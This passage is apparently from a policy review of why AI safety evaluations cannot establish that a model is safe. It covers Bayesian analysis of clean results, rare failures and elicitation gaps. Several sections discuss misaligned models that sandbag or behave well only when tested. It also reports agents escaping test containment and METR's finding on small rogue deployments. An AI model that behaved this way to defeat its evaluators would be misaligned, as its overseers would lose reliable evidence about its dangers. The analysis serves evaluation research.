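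He thinks both readings are too simple. Models often gain dangerous abilities as they improve in general, so showing that testers can draw one out may be little evidence of whether it will cause harm. But users also prompt models to do bad things, so the fact that testers asked for a behavior is a poor reason to excuse it when a single prompt could lead to disaster. He suggests more tests of propensity where the worry is that a model will misbehave by itself. Where the worry is misuse, he wants testers to explain how much harm the model's help would add.

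### If testing became compulsory

Some of these harms would exist even if nobody had ever tested a model. Without rules, developers could still release dangerous models and would not have to prove them safe. Crowding out and habituation occur only when tests exist and the government either has passed no binding rule or lets developers ignore bad results. Testers' dependence on developers and the contradictory readings come from testing itself, so a legislature would face them too.

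Whether required tests do harm depends largely on what the law requires after a bad result. Illinois will require the largest developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and to publish summaries. These audits can reveal that a company has broken its obligations, but requiring them does not prohibit the release of a model that does badly on a test. If a law required tests but no response to them, Leicht's worry about habit would grow, because the public would see more bad results, now with official standing, followed by releases as usual. A law that required a delay or a safeguard whenever a test flagged a risk would remove most of that worry.

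Alfour might still object to such a law. He wants a ban on superintelligence, and compulsory testing could draw political effort away from that goal, just as he believes voluntary testing draws it away from regulation. The inequality above would still apply, with *g* now standing for the effect of a ban and *v* for the effect of the testing law. It would be harder to satisfy, because compulsory tests with consequences should prevent dangerous releases far more often than voluntary ones.

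A legal right of access would make it harder for a developer to punish a critical tester. The EU's code of practice already asks its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. But a developer that chooses its own auditor would keep some influence, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The overlap in staff between auditors and developers could even increase at first, because more audits would need more experts, and most of them work in the industry.

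Legislators would also have to define what counts as failing. Leicht imagines them trying to decide how much scheming should bar a developer from releasing a model. Safety advocates would want to block any model that testers can get to scheme at all, while opponents would call those demonstrations toy examples. They would argue about this while drafting the rule, before they knew which company's model would fail.

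## The case that tests can warn of danger but cannot establish safety

Once a legislature has decided what counts as failing a test, it must still decide what passing allows a developer to do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that passing should entitle the developer to very little. Both were then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about advanced AI.

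### A lower bound but no upper bound

A success proves that a model has an ability, so successes set a lower bound on what it can do. But even this bound is a poor guide to how the model will do on different tasks. If a model correctly answers 60% of a sample from a standard set of cybersecurity questions, testers can expect about 60% on the rest of the set. Real attackers don't draw their tasks from that set, and the model may do much better on the tasks they choose.

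A model's failure on a test does not establish the limit of what it can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers drew out its full abilities. Someone may later train the model further or build it better tools, and scores have sometimes jumped as a result. Barnett and Thiergart add that models can learn from material in their prompts. A model with most of the skills for an attack might pick up the missing one during the attack, and even a model that narrowly failed at every part of the attack in testing might improve enough to succeed.

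A developer knows from testing that its precautions must cover the abilities its model has shown, but not how much further they must go. Barnett and Thiergart would set danger thresholds much lower than would be necessary if the tests were reliable.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states the argument mathematically for one kind of ability, telling inputs apart. For example, an examiner who can tell ten wines apart and tests a candidate on all ten will notice if the candidate confuses two of them, because the candidate has to give the same answer for both. But a candidate who can tell twenty wines apart can answer as if she could tell only ten apart, and the examiner cannot detect this.

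Mahran groups all possible inputs by whether an agent can tell them apart. If the model distinguishes every pair of inputs that the evaluator does, it can in principle pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided every input has an acceptable reply. Mahran concludes that testers who observe only behaviour cannot show that a model lacks an ability unless the model cooperates. Even an evaluator who makes finer distinctions cannot tell a perfect imitation of a weaker model from the weaker model itself.

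The proof shows that suitable answers exist, but Mahran leaves open whether a real model could work them out. The result limits what anyone can prove about an ideal deceiver, but today's models may deceive clumsily enough for testers to catch them.

The weaker claim, that current tests cannot rule out an ability, has become widely accepted since 2024. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, accepted it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as developers that could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models.

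### Misuse and misalignment

The lack of an upper bound on a model's capabilities matters less when the danger is a person misusing the model, because testers then need to know only what people could get it to do. A test that finds no dangerous capability rules out misuse if the testers considered every threat and got at least as much out of the model as any attacker could, even if the model is capable of more.

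A misaligned system, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, can use abilities that no person has found, so testers need *T* to be close to *M*. *M* is at least as large as *A*, because no attacker can get more out of a model than it has. Nobody knows how to measure *M*.

Developers can give testers an advantage over attackers by providing a version of the model without safety training and letting testers train it further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. The advantage disappears if thieves copy the model's weights or the developer publishes them, so a safety case that relies on it also depends on the company's computer security. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that security at the leading developers was far too weak to keep out determined states.

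Testers can probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a state's specialists, whose abilities are secret. A state with good hackers may not bother with a model weaker than they are, unless the model allows attacks on a much larger scale. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testers could assess misuse in principle, but that current tests very likely miss important threats or abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable way to assess a misaligned system, which might find a way to cause harm that no human has considered or fail a test on purpose. Some researchers propose training the model on correct answers to reveal an ability it is hiding. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known software flaws, but if the model has discovered a new kind of flaw, nobody can write the training examples.

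Tests of a model's propensity to do harm are no better at establishing safety. Testers can build a honeypot, a situation in which a model seems able to do harm unnoticed. An attempt to do harm shows that the model is misaligned, but a model that makes no attempt may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

METR looks for other evidence in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the model unlikely to be able or inclined to mislead testers significantly without leaving traces, but described its evidence for this as weak.

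### Early warnings and safety buffers

Developers who find no precursor capabilities in a model assume they can safely train a somewhat more powerful one. Some call the gap between precursor and dangerous capabilities a "safety buffer". Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the companies' own safety rules, both discussed this buffer.

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this plan could fail. One is that the tests are too far apart. Suppose a developer tests after every *D* doublings of the computing power used in training, and the dangerous ability appears *g* doublings after the precursor. If *g* is smaller than *D*, both may appear between two tests. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point in the interval, the chance that a test catches it in time is *g*/*D*. For example, if the dangerous ability appears one doubling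 after the precursor and the developer tests every two doublings, it gets a warning half the time.

More frequent testing would help, but nobody knows *g*, and it may be zero, which would leave no warning period. A single advance, such as a better method of elicitation, could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together. A developer that schedules its tests by computing power may also miss progress that comes from better algorithms.

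Barnett and Thiergart accept that models probably gain some abilities in a predictable order. For example, a model will likely be able to write simple programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they think nobody can yet justify relying on such an order where the danger is catastrophic.

If earlier tests fail to warn of an ability that people could misuse, testers may still find it in the finished model and stop its release. But a misaligned system could do harm during training or internal use, before the final test.

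The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts basic precursor skills alongside simplified tests of self-replication and AI research. Such charts can show which abilities came first in past models, but not whether the next model will develop them in the same order.

Barnett and Thiergart suggest that forecasters could earn some trust through a record of successful predictions, which did not exist in 2024. METR has since begun making predictions. In November 2025 it projected that, in the worst case, OpenAI's models would be able to complete tasks of 13 hours 25 minutes half the time by April 2026. It considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying. But it assumed that the trend would not be broken by a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, the kind of event that worries Barnett and Thiergart. METR's June 2026 estimates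 for GPT-5.6 Sol varied too widely to show whether OpenAI's models had followed the projected trend.

### Declaring and defending the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, their other 2024 paper, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and defend every assumption behind a safety claim based on tests. Outside experts would review those arguments. Developers could withhold details that might alert attackers to a new threat.

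A claim about an existing model needs three assumptions: complete coverage of threats, valid proxy tasks and adequate elicitation.

A claim about future models needs seven. Developers must:

- anticipate the new threats;
- have proxy tasks that measure the precursors well;
- know that the dangerous abilities cannot develop without the precursors;
- elicit the precursors adequately;
- have a large enough buffer;
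- track everything that makes models more capable;
- forecast accurately from what they measure.

Barnett and Thiergart are relatively optimistic about tracking the causes of progress, if the law makes developers report them honestly. They think nobody can currently defend the assumption about the buffer.

Under their proposal, development would stop if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the developer could not defend its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". This is a severe demand, because one false assumption is enough to undermine the claim. If each assumption independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be a 73% chance that all three for an existing model held, and a 48% chance that all seven for future models did. To be 95% sure of all seven, a developer would need more than 99% confidence in each.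 A false assumption would remove a reason for trusting a test that found no danger, though it would not make the model dangerous.

Testers have since adopted part of the proposal. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered during the evaluation of GPT-5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed five key assumptions beside OpenAI's assurances. One assurance was that OpenAI had shared any technique it knew would drastically improve the model's performance. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Readers can now see some of the assumptions, but the support for them is still largely the developer's own statements.

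### Harm before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR questioned the focus on testing just before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers.

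METR adds that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its own staff from using it, but someone can still steal the weights. METR therefore wanted developers to test models before widespread internal use, improve security, monitor what models do inside the company and disclose more to the public. It still called testing before release "likely a necessary measure".

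Later events support the argument about timing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its public announcement. Testing can itself cause harm. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped controlled environments during security tests and hacked other companies. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent those hacks.

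METR has begun to examine directly how AI companies use their own models internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

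METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another round for August to October 2026. In the first round, companies could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their confidential information. The finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust is also a claim about what they cannot do, so it needs the same kind of defence as a clean result from a pre-release test.

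### How much evidence is enough

Barnett and Thiergart's critics can reply that in any field, no finite amount of evidence can rule out every danger. Engineers cannot prove that an airliner will never crash, yet regulators approve airliners. On this view, a regulator should ask for enough evidence to show that the risk is acceptably low, and for more evidence where the possible harm is greater.

Safety engineers use that standard, but they don't accept tests alone as meeting it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, note that the aviation, car, nuclear and medical device industries never treat product testing as sufficient. Those industries also want evidence about the process and the organisation behind a product. The comparison with aircraft also doesn't address deception, because an airframe cannot recognise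 a test and deliberately underperform.

Barrett, Bloomfield and four others spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the best humans and some awareness of its own situation, and that its tests had not found enough of either. The reviewers found that the results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in actual use.

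The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires so much stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update sent millions of orders in 45 minutes, with no deception involved. A better test of stealth would not have resolved this objection to DeepMind's argument.

Even if a clean test result is only weak evidence of safety, it lowers the probability of danger whenever safe models produce clean results more often than dangerous models do. If a regulator gave clean results no weight, a developer whose safety case rested on tests could never get approval, however good the tests were.

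Barnett and Thiergart do not go quite that far, because they would accept a clean result once the developer had defended the assumptions behind it. A developer might be able to do this where the danger is misuse, but Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to do it for a misaligned system. Their rule would therefore in practice halt the development of any system capable enough for misalignment to be catastrophic. They admit that they cannot adequately say what would make such a system safe. A government might reasonably want this halt, but it should defend it as a ban, since no test result could lift it.

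*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a clean test result could support approval. The model would have to fail the proxy tasks even after being trained on them, and remain unable to do them for as long as it was in use. The testers would also have to be about as good as both users and the AI at finding ways to do harm. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers could ever show they had matched the AI.

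Knowing how a system works can sometimes set an upper limit on its abilities, which tests cannot do. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model whose design and training data show that it cannot process audio. Nobody understands current models well enough to rule out most dangerous abilities this way.

Experience with earlier models gives a less certain bound on what a new model can do. METR treats its benchmark scores as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in the world, because earlier agents usually did worse outside the tests. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A regulator could reasonably give this pattern some weight when a new model closely resembles those already in use. The pattern would be much less useful for a model that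 had improved suddenly, the case Barnett and Thiergart fear most.

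## How much a clean result should lower the estimate of danger

A regulator can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a clean result should lower the estimated probability that a model is dangerous. The calculation requires estimates of three numbers: the test's sensitivity *s*, its false alarm rate *f*, and the prior *p*, which is the probability, before testing, that the model is dangerous.

Suppose a regulator gives a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the test flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous. The test would flag 60 of those and miss 40. It would also flag 90 of the 900 safe models and give the other 810 a clean result. Of the 850 models with a clean result, 40 are dangerous, or 4.7%. Of the 150 flagged models, 60 are dangerous, or 40%. Statisticians call these updated probabilities posteriors. In symbols,

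P(dangerous, given a clean result) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

P(dangerous, given a flag) = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The rule is simpler in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A clean result multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), which is 0.44 in this example, and a flag multiplies them by *s*/*f*, which is 6. Everyone who accepts the figures for the test should use the same multipliers, whatever their prior. After a clean result, someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous should lower that estimate to 31%, and someone who started at 1% should lower it to 0.4%. These two people could therefore disagree about releasing the model even if they agree about the test.

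If the sensitivity is only 20%, a clean result lowers the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 9.0%, and a flag raises it to 18%. If the sensitivity is 10%, the same as the false alarm rate, the test provides no evidence, because it flags dangerous and safe models equally often. Some existing tests come close to this for particular harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that researchers trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

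In the running example, the regulator has an 85% chance of seeing a clean result, which lowers its estimate of danger to 4.7%, and a 15% chance of seeing a flag, which raises it to 40%. Weighted by those chances, the two estimates average 10%, which is the regulator's prior. This average always equals the prior, so anyone who would become more worried after a flag must become at least slightly less worried after a clean result.

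A second clean result lowers the estimate of danger further, to 2.1%, if the two tests err independently. If the second test has exactly the same blind spots as the first, the estimate stays at 4.7%.

### Easy tests and hard tests

Luca Righetti seems to trust clean results much more than Barnett and Thiergart do. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, August 2024), he considers how a company could find out whether its model can teach an amateur to make a biological weapon. He says of the available tests that "If an AI fails, it's probably safe", but success doesn't show that it is dangerous.

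Righetti's examples run from easy tests to hard ones. Models had already scored in the top 1% of participants in the Biology Olympiad, a school competition. On harder questions commissioned by AISI, they did as well as doctoral students who had an hour per question and could search the internet. Neither result shows that a model can help someone make a weapon, because laboratory work also requires people to adapt a written procedure to their own equipment and work out why it failed. When the start-up Future House tested models on diagnosing such failures, they did much worse than researchers with doctorates. After a result like that, the chief executive in Righetti's hypothetical case can release the model with some relief.

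The reasoning is that a model able to coach an amateur through making a virus would find the exam questions easy, so few dangerous models would fail and the test has high sensitivity. Many harmless models also answer the questions correctly, so the test raises many false alarms. Hardly any harmless model completes a hard, realistic test, but a dangerous model may also fail it, for instance because the testers gave it poor tools. The table uses invented figures for an easy and a hard test, with the same 10% prior as before.

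| Test | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Danger after a clean result | Danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 60% | 10% | 4.7% | 40% |
| Easy | 95% | 50% | 1.1% | 17% |
| Hard | 20% | 1% | 8.2% | 69% |

Much of the apparent conflict between Righetti's remark and Barnett and Thiergart's warning arises because they have different tests in mind. Righetti's remark fits the easy test, where a clean result lowers the estimate of danger to nearly zero and a flag raises it only slightly. Barnett and Thiergart's warning fits the hard test, where a flag raises the estimate sharply and a clean result barely changes it.

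Some doubt remains after a clean result. Barnett and Thiergart question whether anyone can be sure that a test is easy enough for nearly every dangerous model to succeed at it. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of a set of common software flaws in one study and 71%, on a single attempt, after other researchers gave it better tools. They also point out that a model may not gain abilities in the same order as humans. A language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people have missed, and a textbook biology exam might not reveal this.

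A commenter under Righetti's post raises a related doubt about how much protection the need for practical skill provides, noting that they learned to use a pipette in high school and that many people have worked in a laboratory for a month or more. A model that cannot teach an amateur might still give someone with that experience the knowledge they lack. If such doubts lower the easy test's estimated sensitivity from 95% to 60%, a clean result leaves the estimate of danger at 8.2% instead of 1.1%, which is no more reassuring than a clean result on the hard test.

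A clean result also covers only the danger the test measures. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) include this restriction when they restate Righetti's point in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Suppose half of the 10% danger in the running example comes from biology and half from something the test ignores, and no model is dangerous in both ways. The test flags 60% of the biologically dangerous models but only 10% of the other dangerous models, the same rate at which it flags safe ones. It therefore flags 35% of all dangerous models, and a clean result lowers the total estimated danger from 10% to 7.4%.

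As models improve, they succeed at the easy tests, and developers replace those tests with harder ones. Clean results then become less reassuring, though they look the same in a safety report. If a model succeeds at the easy test in the table but fails the hard one, and the two tests err independently, the probability that it is dangerous is about 15%, higher than before testing. A developer who reported only the clean result on the hard test would suggest that the danger had fallen.

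Righetti wants tests whose results would be hard to dispute, and he proposes starting from an ideal one. Amateurs would each get $50,000, a simple laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. He thinks decision-makers might accept that the model was dangerous if the AI group did much better. He admits that people could still argue about whether 5% or 50% of the amateurs would have to succeed to require drastic action.

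If 100 amateurs in this trial tried with the AI's help and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

### Failures too rare to show up in testing

The 3% comes from the probability of passing every test, which is (1 − *e*)ⁿ if a model fails each of *n* independent tests with probability *e*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, meaning that a model that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 tests.

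People may use a released model far more often than that. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. A million uses would produce 3,000 failures at a rate of 0.3%, or 100 at a rate of 0.01%. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. The study compares a strict definition that counts only harmful answers with a broader one that adds failures to refuse and a still broader one that also adds gibberish.

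The sensitivity used in Bayes' rule depends on the number of tests. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves once in 10,000 uses and a safe model never does. A run of 1,000 tests then has a sensitivity of 9.5%, so a clean result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 9.1%. Reaching the running example's 60% sensitivity would require about 9,200 tests. After 30,000 clean tests, the probability would fall to a little over 0.5%.

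Testers sometimes ask a model each question only once or a few times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) measured a failure rate of about 5.5% at the model's least random setting. If failures at that rate are independent, three queries have an 84% chance of finding none. The study's estimates of the failure rate were near zero with few samples, then rose and leveled off as more were taken.

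The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble what users will ask. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that released models receive more inputs than testers give them, and more varied ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used another AI model to rewrite harmful queries in 25 different ways and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A thousand repetitions of one wording are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand questions drawn from real use. However, the same study found that testing many queries can give accurate estimates of the risk on queries nobody has tried.

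*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves when such estimates are justified. If testers know the mix of tasks that users will bring and sample from it at random, they can estimate the average failure rate without knowing anything about how the model works. If the model will serve several groups of users whose tasks have nothing in common, they may need a separate sample for each group. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many tests.

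A model's average performance is often the wrong measure of a catastrophic danger, because even one failure may be too many. Wu and colleagues show that testers who see only a model's answers, and try only a small part of a large set of tasks, cannot in general establish that it handles every task correctly, because all its errors may lie among the tasks they did not try. This holds even when the number of queries exceeds the length of a complete description of the model.

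*Hair-Trigger Alignment* adds that a model's good answers to a fixed set of questions cannot guarantee its behaviour after the developer updates it.

### A thousand clean tests

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues show how much the value of a clean result depends on assumptions about the model. They imagine a company that has built a coding assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write code with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if all of them are clean. Customers then use it 10,000 times.

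Suppose an AI assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and it passes 1,000 tests for insecure code. An aligned assistant would always pass. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code at random 1% of the time, its chance of passing every test is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The clean result then lowers the probability of misalignment from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 23,000. But if a misaligned assistant behaves well whenever someone tests it, it would also always pass, and the probability would stay at 1 in 2 no matter how many tests were run.

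Even a small doubt about which assumption is right limits how far clean tests can lower the estimate of danger. Suppose the company is 99% sure that a misaligned assistant would misbehave at random, and allows a 1% chance that it would behave well under test. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability of misalignment is about 1%, which is over 200 times higher than the company would have calculated without the doubt. Further tests would hardly reduce it. To lower it much more, the company would need evidence that a misaligned assistant would not behave well under test.

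Kovařík and colleagues also consider cases between these extremes. In one, the assistant cannot tell a test from real use, and it misbehaves at the rate that gets the most insecure code into use. If it gains nothing from writing secure code, that rate is about one in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it writes insecure code 10 times on average in the 10,000 uses. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to 27%.

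If the company ran 10,000 tests, the assistant's best rate would fall to about one in 10,000, and it would still pass 37% of the time. The company would be no surer that the assistant was aligned, but could expect one piece of insecure code instead of ten. Extra testing can therefore reduce harm without improving the estimate of misalignment, so a regulator should ask what a clean result implies about both the chance of misalignment and the expected harm.

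This version's result depends heavily on the preferences assumed for the assistant. Kovařík and colleagues' formula implies that an assistant that gained even a thousandth as much from secure code as from insecure code would never write insecure code. They describe their models as basic illustrations and warn against treating the results as facts about real systems.

In another case, the assistant occasionally comes across a clue that shows whether it is in a test or in use. If clues are common in use, a misaligned assistant may do best to write secure code until a clue shows it is in use. Every test then comes back clean, and testers learn nothing by running more. If clues are common in tests but rare in use, it may do best to misbehave whenever it sees no clue. Testers could then catch it in a test where it sees no clue, so extra tests can help. A regulator therefore cannot assume that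 a longer run of clean tests is stronger evidence than a shorter one.

In the example so far, the company recognises every piece of insecure code and treats a single one as proof of misalignment. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that a real evaluator could do either. If some harmful code looks just like good code, a misaligned assistant can write that code in every test, so a clean result is no evidence against misalignment. Aligned assistants also make mistakes. One that made an innocent error in one task out of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of making at least one in the company's tests, so a rule that rejected assistants for any error would reject most such assistants. With more tests, it would reject even more of them unless the company allowed a few errors.

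### The worst case

In the single-author preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) tries to quantify how wrong a tester can be. The paper considers a model that is unsafe only on certain inputs, which it calls triggers, that are rare in testing but may be common in use. For example, developers might test a self-driving car almost entirely in good weather, but its owner might live where it snows.

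The proof makes strong assumptions. The unsafe model's outputs are identical to a safe model's on every input except triggers, where they are completely different. The tester draws questions at random from the test set, sees only the outputs and has no data from real use. Unless a test happens to include a trigger, the tester gets the same evidence from both models and has to make the same estimate of risk for both.

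Let *e* be the share of triggers among test inputs, *d* their share in use, and *L* the extra harm on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unsafe model is riskier in use than the safe one by at least *dL*. After *n* tests, whatever method the tester uses, the average error for at least one of the two models is at least (*dL*/4)(1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *ne* is no more than one sixth, this is at least 5/24 of *dL*, or about a fifth of the minimum extra risk.

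For a trigger that makes up one in 1,000 test inputs, that condition covers up to 166 tests. Srivastava calculates that a tester needs 1,000 tests on average to hit such a trigger, and 2,996 for a 95% chance of doing so. The arithmetic is the same as for rare failures, but the consequence is worse. A thousand clean tests show that the failure rate is probably below 0.3% on inputs like those in the test. But the car's owner may meet snow on nearly every trip, so the owner's failure rate could be close to 100%.

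The bound applies to the worst case. Srivastava built the unsafe models to make testing as hard as possible, and acknowledges that the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything like them. The preprint also gives two different bounds for testers who choose each question based on earlier answers. The bound in the posted abstract depends on how common triggers are in use, while the full text gives a smaller one that depends on how common they are in testing.

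Inspecting the model's internals can get around the limit. Srivastava imagines a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity and indicates whether an input has set off the trigger. The probe's quality is its sensitivity minus its false alarm rate, and the number of samples needed is proportional to one over the square of its quality. A probe with the running example's figures, 60% and 10%, has a quality of 0.5 and needs four times as many samples as a perfect one. The proof of the exact formula contains abandoned steps and a correction, so the general relationship deserves more trust than the constants.

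The probe examines inputs from real use, so the trigger's rarity in the test set no longer matters. But testers must know the probe's accuracy, and before release they have no inputs from real use to measure it on. They can build a sample that resembles the expected use, but Srivastava shows that the possible error then grows in proportion to the mismatch between the two.

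## How large the blind spots of current tests are

The test in the running example flags 60% of dangerous models, but that figure is only an illustration. Researchers seldom measure the sensitivity of real tests. They measure things that affect it, such as how far a model's score rises with better tools, how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and whether people with a model's help get further with the dangerous task.

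### Tools and token budgets

Barnett and Thiergart's example of weak elicitation is GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% on one class of software flaw. The first score came from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that Meta released in 2024. The model was given the source code of a small program and had to reply with a single string of text that would exploit a flaw in it. It could not write out any reasoning or test its answer first. No model did well, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

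Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought Meta's test was unrealistically difficult, because human researchers try an idea, see what happens and try again. They let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts and an automatic check on its answers. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the maximum of 1 with ten attempts. With Meta's original prompt it scored only 0.20 even with 20 attempts, so repetition alone would not have revealed the ability. Adding one sentence that told the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a flaw raised its score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72.

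Meta's score was far too low, but its conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they could make a difference to security researchers' daily work. These exercises always contain a flaw to find, whereas much of the real work is finding the right place to look.

By 2026 the size of the token budget had become another large source of error. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports experiments that AISI ran with Irregular, another group that tests models' hacking abilities. Extra tokens had rarely helped older models much, because they lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. But models released from November 2025 onwards could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only when the budget rose from 10 million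 to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A developer with a danger threshold of 20% would then flag the model only if it tested with the larger budget.

The gap was larger still when UK AISI measured the longest hacking tasks, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14 for the leading models. The longest task UK AISI has reported for its suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is presumably an extrapolation.

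The larger budget also made the trend among models from the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. The low-budget trend was therefore unreliable, since a reliable trend requires the error to stay constant. A government that followed it would underestimate both the current models' abilities and how fast models were improving.

Not every test has this problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers gave six models much larger compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

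| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
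| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual token budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely rose with more than 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On AISI's 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so nobody knows where their scores would have levelled off.

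AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work. Similarly, its researchers found that repeated attempts at Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points if the model was told after each one whether it was right, but only 9 if it wasn't. An attacker can usually see whether attack code has worked, but someone following a laboratory protocol may wait days to find out, so testers shouldn't assume that the cyber results carry over to biology.

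Even within cybersecurity, a larger budget does not always raise scores much. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget brought one model only a negligible gain on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and its rate of success slowed after about 150,000 tokens. Testers can plot the score against the budget to see whether it has levelled off. If the curve is still rising at the end, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence of the model's ability, but only for the tools and prompts they used.

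The software around the model, often called a harness, also affects its score. On the first stage of *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), in which a model must find a flaw and make a program crash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 18.1% of the time in one harness and 9.3% in another. Both runs had the same limits of $10 and 90 minutes. In the older *CyberGym* (2025), four harnesses running GPT-4.1 had similar scores but solved different tasks. Together they solved 18.4%, nearly double the best single result. Some of that gain comes from having four attempts instead of one, but an attacker can also make four attempts.

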